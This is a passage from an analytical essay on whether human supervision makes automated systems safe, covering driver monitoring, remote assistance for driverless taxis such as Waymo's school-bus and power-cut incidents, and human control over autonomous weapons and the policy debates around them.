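Car makers try to prevent lapses by monitoring the driver. Some systems measure force on the steering wheel, while others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford's camera system warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The system issued a warning when the driver looked away for five seconds, long enough to travel about 167 metres at the Ford's speed. But a 0.4-second glance at the road restarted the count, so the driver could look away most of the time without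 triggering another warning.

In a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia in March 2024, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead, but she was probably using a phone held in her line of sight. She was also impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 miles an hour over the limit. The NTSB has recommended that Ford's system add up repeated short glances and distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object in front of it. Better software could do both, so monitoring may still be workable despite these failures.

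In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the researcher Alexandra Mueller calls escalating reminders that use several kinds of signal very effective at changing drivers' behaviour. But drivers learned how the reminders worked. The longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a reminder stopped.

Another approach is to leave the driver something to do, such as making small steering adjustments without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners of cars that allow this were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would drive hands-free in a tense situation. The survey did not measure how they actually drove.

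Better driver attention should eventually reduce crashes, but so far there is little clear evidence that it has. According to IIHS, studies of BMW and Nissan cars found no safety gain from partial automation beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. These cars had been on the road for several years, and newer driver monitoring may do better. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a machine and a supervising driver will naturally catch each other's mistakes.

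### Where human backup works

Trained test drivers have a better record. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers just over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven with a trained operator at the wheel. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would otherwise have done. It counted 29 contacts with other road users or objects that operators had prevented, and 18 that happened. Most were minor, and the count of prevented contacts depends on Waymo's simulator, but the data are direct evidence that people can correct a driving system in time.

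Airline crews have done the same after much more serious failures. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the wing's angle to the air, and the flight computers pitched the nose down twice. The aircraft lost 650 feet in the first dive, and the two dives injured more than 100 people. But it was cruising at 37,000 feet, so the pilots had room to recover, and they landed safely. A crew also saved the Lion Air 737 MAX the day before it crashed, by switching off the motor that was pushing the nose down. The next crew faced the same fault and did not find that solution, so even professional pilots cannot always be relied on to recover from such failures.

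In the successful cases, the supervisors were professionals who practised and expected the machine to fail sometimes. They could feel or see that something was wrong, knew a simple action that would help, and had enough time or space to take it. Airliners also carry two pilots, who can share the work and check each other. Uber's crash in Tempe showed that training is not enough by itself. The operator was trained but was alone in the car, because Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one a few months earlier.

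An ordinary driver in a Level 2 car usually has none of this support except the brake pedal. The fourth premise is plausible for a rested professional in a slow car or a high-flying aircraft, but weak for a lone motorist who has watched the same system work for months at motorway speed. A taxi company could put a trained operator in every car, as Waymo did during testing, but paying those operators would bring back the main cost that driverless taxis are supposed to remove.

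## Remote assistance for vehicles without a driver

Companies employ people in offices who each help many driverless vehicles, rather than putting a trained person in each one. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares this work at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to a dispatcher advising a human driver about an unusual road closure. Aurora was one of seven companies that described their remote staff in letters to the US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The letters are the companies' own accounts, but they show fairly clearly what remote staff can and can't do.

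### From the car's doubt to a person's answer

A Waymo taxi may come to a parked lorry and a row of cones that leave only a narrow gap. According to Waymo's letter, the car's software contacts remote assistance when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could confidently carry on alone. The system assigns the request to an available worker, whom Waymo calls an agent and has certified for that kind of question. The agent views the scene through the car's sensors and answers a question or suggests a path. The software checks a suggested path against its current sensor readings and can refuse it or wait. In one Waymo video, a car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path. After handling a request, the agent returns to a pool to wait for the next car.

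Waymo says the average exchange between a car and a remote agent takes seconds, during which the car continues to make its own decisions. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the issue before the agent replies. Some requests are only to check whether the car is clean or empty. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions.

Other companies have similar arrangements. A Motional taxi stops safely, then sends a remote agent a proposed plan to approve or change. May Mobility's agents approve driving choices that fall outside a vehicle's normal limits. If nobody answers an Aurora lorry, it should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

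Remote agents' answers can also help fill gaps in training data, because Motional can turn the paths they have reviewed into training examples. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they do not show whether its cars need help less often overall.

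### Assistance and remote driving

All seven companies provide remote assistance, which leaves the driving to the vehicle. Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take direct control once the car has slowed to 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. This lets Tesla move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it.

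Waymo says it has never used remote drivers. In a 2025 audit, the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's practice matched the industry's guidance on remote assistance. But if a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained remote agent can move it forward onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, at a fixed steering angle. This comes close to remote driving, though Waymo says nobody had used the tool outside training.

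Transmission delay, or latency, matters much more for remote driving. If the picture takes 300 milliseconds to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react and the command takes 80 milliseconds to return, a car at 30 miles an hour travels 18.5 metres before it responds. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour, it travels about 6 metres.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven companies. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, and that no federal standards govern remote assistance. Some rules do apply to individual companies. Zoox, for example, operates under a federal exemption that requires it to train remote staff and file reports.

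The companies gave different reasons for withholding the numbers. In its letter, May Mobility argues that companies measure interventions differently, so the figures could mislead. Waymo considers its figures trade secrets and says the number of requests reveals little about its software, because the software resolves most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting raw requests, but Waymo also withheld another figure Markey had asked for, the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan. That share would leave out the requests the software resolved alone.

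Staffing gives only a rough upper limit on how often agents help. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. If every agent worked without a pause and took 30 seconds per request, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or about one every three miles. The actual number of requests is probably far lower, but Waymo has not published enough to show whether a person helps every ten miles or every thousand.

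Cummings is right that these companies rely on remote staff, but the staff do not directly supervise the cars. Waymo's agents do not watch cars for signs of trouble. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when software assigns it to them.

Markey's office was also concerned about latency, which varied widely between companies.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Longest delay reported |
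|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, centres in the Philippines | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of no research that sets a limit for remote assistance. It criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, whose connections are a tenth of a second slower. That difference matters little when the whole exchange takes seconds. If an answer takes five seconds, a car going 25 miles an hour travels 56 metres in that time.

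Waymo accepts that remote assistance is not meant to prevent imminent collisions. A remote agent can therefore act in time, as the fourth premise requires, only if the car can wait safely for an answer.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Waymo's problems with school buses began with cars that stopped but then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a driverless Waymo came out of a side street beside a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and said earlier incidents of this kind were very likely, given how far Waymo's cars drive.

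The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to check footage from its bus cameras, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The bus drivers had not reported any Waymos, but the cameras had recorded many. By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations, it told Waymo in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The recordings ran from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That is an average of about 1.5 violations a week.

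Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a conflict between two goals. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop for school buses, but also to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, a car that had stopped correctly could drive on because its software calculated that it was in the bus's way. The car had detected the bus, so better sensors or more pictures of buses would not obviously have prevented the mistake. Waymo's description does not suggest that the software registered any uncertainty, so there may have been nothing to trigger a request for help.

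Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The school district said five violations occurred that month after an update, according to Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software. The district asked Waymo not to operate while children travelled to and from school, but the company refused. On 5 December Waymo announced a recall and again declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

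Waymo's explanation may not cover every case. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations. The August release did not reach most cars until mid-September. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 to late January 2026, though *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives six. Any violations before the August release must have had another cause.

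The violations continued after the recall. Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry to determine whether the correction had worked in 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But Austin's figures include only five violations after mid-November, so NHTSA probably knows of later cases or counts them differently.

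Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, since a new school year had begun by then, but a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras. A city without these cameras could easily miss the same behaviour.

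Waymo maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A proper comparison requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus, a figure that NHTSA has requested from Waymo.

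A rough calculation supports Koopman's view. If people commit 10,000 violations in a 36-week school year, they would commit about 3,500 in the period when Waymo's cars committed 19. Waymo's rate would match theirs only if its cars made up about one in every 180 vehicles that meet a stopped school bus. That share seems high for one taxi fleet in a city of about a million people.

### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

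In one of the later incidents, the software did request help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus from behind.

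The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Two days later, another Waymo was involved in an incident with a bus on a route for children with special needs, but the board has not described what remote staff did in that case.

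Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence, and whether a slow connection meant the agent saw an outdated picture. Both explanations are unlikely. The agent was in Michigan, and only Waymo's staff in the Philippines lack American licences. The stop arms were still extended when the car moved off, so a picture from half a second earlier should have shown much the same scene.

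The agent may simply have misread the picture or answered too quickly. Waymo judges its agents partly on how long they take, which could encourage haste, but there is no evidence that it did here. The NTSB's preliminary account did not determine the cause. The agency had said in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That is easier when the advice is a path, because the car can check whether a cyclist or a wall is in the way. Here the software needed a fact it could not determine itself, so it had less basis for rejecting the answer. It could still have treated the two possible answers differently, because a wrong "No" could have led to a child's death, while a wrong "Yes" would only have kept the car waiting until the bus left. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that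 lets a car pass a possible school bus, though this would help less if both agents saw the same unclear picture.

This case is unusual evidence against the fourth premise because the person had enough time and was paying attention to the right question, but the car was safer before it received the answer.

### Seeing through the car's own sensors

A remote agent depends on the same sensors as the software. If fog hides a stopped lorry from the cameras, the agent will not see it either. The agent also cannot judge the depth of floodwater better than the camera view allows. A person in the car could lean forward, open a window to listen to a police officer, or get out and look.

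The agent can interpret the data, as with the empty bag in SAE International's example. It can also use information from outside the car, for instance by telephoning the police or checking whether other cars have met the same flood. Remote assistance helps most when the sensors have recorded a hazard that the software misinterprets, provided the software detects that it needs help.

A remote agent was useful after another Waymo collision. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a vehicle outside her school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car stopped in its lane and the girl, who had minor injuries, walked to the kerb. The remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the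 car to the kerb.

The agent could not have prevented the collision, but the car stayed where it was until someone told it to move. But Waymo's letter describes software that pulls over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. If the software did this with someone under the car, it would repeat the Cruise car's mistake in San Francisco. Waymo does not explain in the letter how the software decides when to stay still.

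### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's account of that day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But the software sometimes sends a person a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

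Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the slow replies added to the congestion. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that some cars froze and blocked others. Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in groups.

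Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it first put its cars on the road, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. Its remedy is to replace some of the human answers with more information about regional outages, so that the cars can cross with less hesitation.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, questions whether a car that waits like this is Level 4. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a Level 4 system awaiting help should keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 may be a better description, since the system then relies on a person to continue. Waymo could reply that a stationary car is usually safer than one that proceeds on incomplete information, which is reasonable for one car but less so when dozens stop on the same streets.

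### When a whole fleet needs help at once

A queue like this can form quickly. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, 25 agents can each answer 120 requests an hour, for a total of 3,000.

Suppose each car needs help once every two hours on an ordinary day. The agents then receive 500 requests an hour, a sixth of what they can handle. If the cars run into difficulties independently, a typical minute brings about 8 requests, give or take 3, and the agents can answer 50. Chance alone will almost never overwhelm them, so a manager might reasonably think the team is too large.

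A power cut removes that independence. If each car reaches 12 dark signals an hour and requests confirmation at a third of them, 4,000 requests arrive every hour. The agents can answer 3,000, so the backlog initially grows by 1,000 an hour.

The backlog will not keep growing at that rate if every car waits for its answer, because a stationary car meets no more dark signals. It levels off when 250 cars are waiting. The other 750 then make four requests an hour each, for a total of 3,000, which is as many as the agents can answer. Each car waits about five minutes for an answer, and at any moment a quarter of the fleet is standing at junctions.

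The company could prevent this backlog by adding nine more agents, or by having its cars request confirmation at fewer than one in four dark signals. Waymo's remedy is closer to the second option, and costs less than keeping spare staff for rare emergencies. It also removes some human checks, so it is safe only if the software can handle those junctions alone. If agents nearly always confirmed the car's own decision, removing those checks would make little difference.

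More agents would not help if the power cut also disabled the mobile network. Smith raises this possibility but does not claim it happened in San Francisco. Several companies say their vehicles can reach a safe stop without a connection, but hundreds of cars might need a street's limited stopping places at once. Smith also saw some driverless taxis blocking others in pictures of the power cut. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each agent sees only one car's request.

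## Weapons that choose targets from sensor data

A weapon searching for a target may have only seconds to act, whereas a driverless taxi can usually wait for a remote worker's answer. The enemy also has good reason to cut the weapon's link to its operator. Learned systems get worse data in war than on a city street, so they need supervision more, but the short time and the vulnerable link make it harder for a supervisor to help.

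After a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, such as the outline of a tank or the signal of a radar. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose operator chooses each target is not autonomous in this sense. Not every autonomous weapon learns from data. Cummings writes that most AI in weapons still follows rules that people wrote, though armed forces are working hard to add learned components.

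### Why war makes the data worse

In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel argues that conflict is too harsh, changeable and hostile for a system to reliably collect the data it needs. Some data will be incomplete because smoke, darkness or walls hide people from the sensors, and some will be unlike anything in the training set. *Popular Science* gives the example of a camera that was trained in the desert glare of an American missile range and misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning.

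People can also make data misleading on purpose. Researchers once got an object-recognition program to identify an apple as an iPod by sticking a label reading "iPod" on it. A robot clearing explosives from a street might similarly ignore a bomb labelled "soccer ball". If a weapon works well, the enemy may learn which features it uses to identify targets and change vehicles, clothing or habits, leaving the training data out of date.

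Holland Michel's "known unknowns" are failures that did not come up in testing. Armed forces know that some will happen but not which ones. For example, an infrared sensor might misidentify a cluster of radiators as a group of people, and soldiers would have no reason to doubt the weapon until the shooting was over. By contrast, if testing shows that a targeting camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that mistake.

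Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure that nobody could have specifically anticipated. But anyone who knows that all autonomous systems fail has some reason to anticipate harm, even without knowing what form it will take.

### Whether failure is inevitable

UNIDIR quoted Holland Michel as saying that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems have failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Imperfect data alone do not make failure inevitable, because a system can act correctly on imperfect data. Repeated use does come close to making it so. If each use has a probability p of failure and the uses are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n uses is

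P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a weapon has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 uses, 63% over 10,000 and more than 99% over 50,000. An army that uses such a weapon widely should therefore expect failures. But the same formula applies to artillery shells and to soldiers, so it does not show that autonomous weapons are worse. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* also criticizes the treatment of reliability by critics as a simple measure that is easy to derive. A weapon may be very reliable against one kind of target in one kind of place and very unreliable in other conditions.

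Even if nobody can foresee the failures, which is the stronger part of Holland Michel's claim, engineers can sometimes limit what those failures do. Missile defence is the best example. A ballistic missile may arrive at 1,500 metres a second, about six times the speed of an airliner. A defensive system that fires only at objects moving that fast towards the place it protects could still fail in ways nobody predicted, such as missing a missile, but it is very unlikely to shoot down an airliner.

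The protection weakens as soon as the target description broadens. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the jet's identification signal was probably not working. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a fast jet descending towards its base could meet them. The known threat from Iraq would have justified much tighter criteria. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

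"Inevitable" fairly describes a weapon in wide use, but it does little to show whether a particular use is acceptable. That depends largely on whether the weapon's intended targets differ physically from the things it must spare. Ballistic missiles differ physically from airliners, but a fighter may not differ from a civilian. A fighter who has just surrendered is protected by law, yet may have the same shape and body heat as a minute earlier.

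### Meaningful human control

Much of the debate about these weapons concerns a demand for "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 takes this to mean that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Diplomats and scholars took up the phrase quickly, partly because it left open what control requires. Georgetown Law notes that the US government has objected to the phrase. US policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

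In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define meaningful human control. They argue that it takes more than having a human present. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on can affect the outcome but has too little information and too few options to control it. Someone who does not understand what the system can do is in a similar position.

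They borrow the idea of "guidance control" from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who used it to explain when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Roughly, a person has this control if the process that leads to the action is the person's own and would respond to good reasons for acting differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this into two conditions for an autonomous system:

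- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: people can always trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for the result.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it runs.

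### A loitering weapon that loses its data link

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a commander sends one to destroy an air-defence radar, and jamming cuts the link ten minutes before the attack. The commander may want the weapon to carry on. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* describes the military appeal of operating without a link, since an enemy then has no link to disrupt or hijack and the weapon loses no time waiting for a command.

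However, a person on foot can cover about 800 metres in ten minutes, so an area that was clear when the link failed may no longer be clear. Suppose an ambulance stops beside the radar. The commander would have called off the attack, but a weapon that detects only radar signals will strike anyway, and tracking fails. A camera, with software that breaks off the attack if vehicles appear nearby, would help only if the software recognised them. The weapon could also break off whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy could defeat it with a cheap jammer.

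Whether responsibility for a strike can be traced to a person depends on what people knew before the launch. If the commander knew that the weapon would continue without a link and could not detect an ambulance, responsibility traces back to the commander. If nobody in the unit or at the manufacturer understood how the weapon would behave once jammed, it can't be traced to anyone. Tracing responsibility to the commander helps a court, but a rule that ensures only that someone is responsible can leave the ambulance crew no safer.

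Even with a working link, an operator who has a blurred picture and three seconds to object has little more control than a person who presses a button when a light comes on.

The tracking condition is hard to verify because engineers would have to know how the weapon responds to facts their tests did not include. The same gap in the data caused the original worry. Holland Michel's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* considers systems that decline a command when obeying it would conflict with a higher goal. A loitering munition of this kind might refuse to hit the ambulance, but only if it had recognised it as one.

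### Banning some weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, holds a similar position.

Their best argument, to my mind the hardest to answer, concerns what sensors can measure.

Whether someone is a lawful target depends on what they are doing, but a camera records only shape, heat and movement. The law also requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and no instrument measures either. Anews reports that the UN human rights office says that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could obtain them.

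Other arguments for a ban concern the machine itself. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) argues that a machine's decision to kill is an affront to the victim's dignity. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges criticisms of this type, including the claim that machines cannot obey the laws of war because they lack compassion. Human soldiers may feel compassion, but they also kill out of fear or anger. This reply does not address the argument about sensors, which would apply even to a machine capable of compassion.

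Cummings thinks a ban on AI in weapons is impractical because household devices and commercial aircraft use the same AI. This would be a good objection to banning the technology, but a treaty can ban a particular use of it. The UN weapons convention, for example, prohibits lasers designed to blind people, while lasers remain legal in surgery and surveying.

### A person for each attack

Some scholars, including Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. An operator who does this may notice something the target description left out, and it is usually clear afterwards who made the decision.

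But people make these decisions badly under pressure. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Cummings, Technology and Society, 2019) describes how American fighter pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this and so could not tell the pilots.

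An operator who approves a machine's suggestion can also act on its mistakes. Holland Michel describes a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports very few civilians in an area. Soldiers acting on the report would not necessarily know it was faulty, and might have no time to check.

The time operators have to intervene depends on the weapon. A missile detected 20 kilometres away and approaching at 900 metres a second arrives in about 22 seconds. Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act, and a barrage may bring dozens of missiles at once. A loitering munition can circle for many minutes. Her claim that weapons move too fast for meaningful oversight is therefore convincing for interceptors, but much less so for a slow drone with a working communications link.

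### Limits on target, place and duration

Commanders can also restrict what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Spazian and colleagues conclude that a weapon that carries out a whole mission by itself is in all likelihood neither feasible, useful nor lawful, but that limited autonomy in certain tasks and conditions could be feasible and lawful. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) similarly argues that a weapon's unpredictability need not rule out its use under restricted conditions, but it would prohibit weapons that allow no human intervention.

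Limiting where a weapon may operate can improve its accuracy more than better software can. Suppose a program recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for military ones. On a battlefield where half the lorries are military, about 99% of the lorries it picks out will be military. On a public road where only 1 in 200 is military, the figure is about 32%, so most of the lorries it picks out will be civilian.

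Limiting a weapon's flight time helps for a similar reason. A munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 50 kilometres in half an hour but only about 8 in five minutes, so a short limit gives it fewer chances to meet something unfamiliar. A time limit is also harder for an enemy to defeat than a geographic boundary, because faked satellite signals may let the weapon leave its permitted area while its computer still calculates a position inside it.

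The main advantage of these limits over supervision is that they don't require anyone to notice a failure as it happens. Their weakness is that someone has to choose them correctly. Civilians may enter an area after the commander has declared it clear, as the ambulance case shows.

### Certification before use

Cummings's alternative is "meaningful human certification", which she proposed in 2019 and still recommends. In the first of its two layers, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. In the second, engineers and the armed forces have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people could in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

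Her best example is the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that uses stored images of the terrain, not machine learning, to reach a fixed and well-mapped target. She says it is much more accurate than a pilot. But accuracy at the second layer cannot correct a mistake at the first. In 1999, faulty maps and a poor review produced the wrong coordinates for an American satellite-guided bomb. It hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of the intended warehouse about 500 yards away, and killed three journalists.

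Certification is far harder for moving targets. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that a weapon misidentifies fewer than 1 target in 1,000, and the result might no longer hold if the enemy changed tactics. Spazian and colleagues warn that autonomous systems can also interact in unexpected ways, so tests of one weapon at a time may miss faults that appear when several operate together.

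Cummings accepts that engineers do not yet know how to test learned systems for such errors, and in 2019 she wrote that learned vision could not meet her standard in the near future. Applying her standard would mean keeping these weapons away from moving targets until learned vision can meet it, so her proposal is closer to a temporary ban than her criticism of bans suggests. She disagrees with people who oppose machines killing people on principle mainly about what should happen if the technology improves. She thinks armed forces would then have a duty to use it, while these opponents would still reject it.

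### The US directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts.

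Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect a base or ship against incoming missiles. In Breaking Defense (2023), the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, once they lost contact, from attacking targets that an operator had not already selected. Under that rule, the munition in the example could still have struck the radar, whether or not an ambulance was there, but could not have searched for another target.

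According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive's 2023 text and ordered a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

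### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, though only its objection to the weapons concerned reliability. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current frontier AI was not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

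The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to allow. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was therefore more about who should judge Claude's reliability than about how reliable it was. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses best, but an armed force knows more about the task and answers to elected politicians.

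Cummings also considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. Some of her evidence is dated, such as the spatial reasoning of GPT-4, which was almost three years old when she wrote. Her more durable point is that these models can give different outputs for the same input, which makes certification harder.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. As of March 2026, they still had not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Before the treaty's review conference that November, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

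Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states had formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. Diplomats told InfoCom (*ΟΗΕ*, 2026) that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

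The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution a month earlier in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. No single country could veto a treaty there, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons could decline to join.

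## How much human control to require as autonomy grows

The fifth premise of the argument for supervision is that the remaining risk is too high without a direct supervisor. That depends on how much risk people will accept. Even if the premise is true, supervision is necessary only if it would reduce the risk enough and no other measure would.

### Four positions

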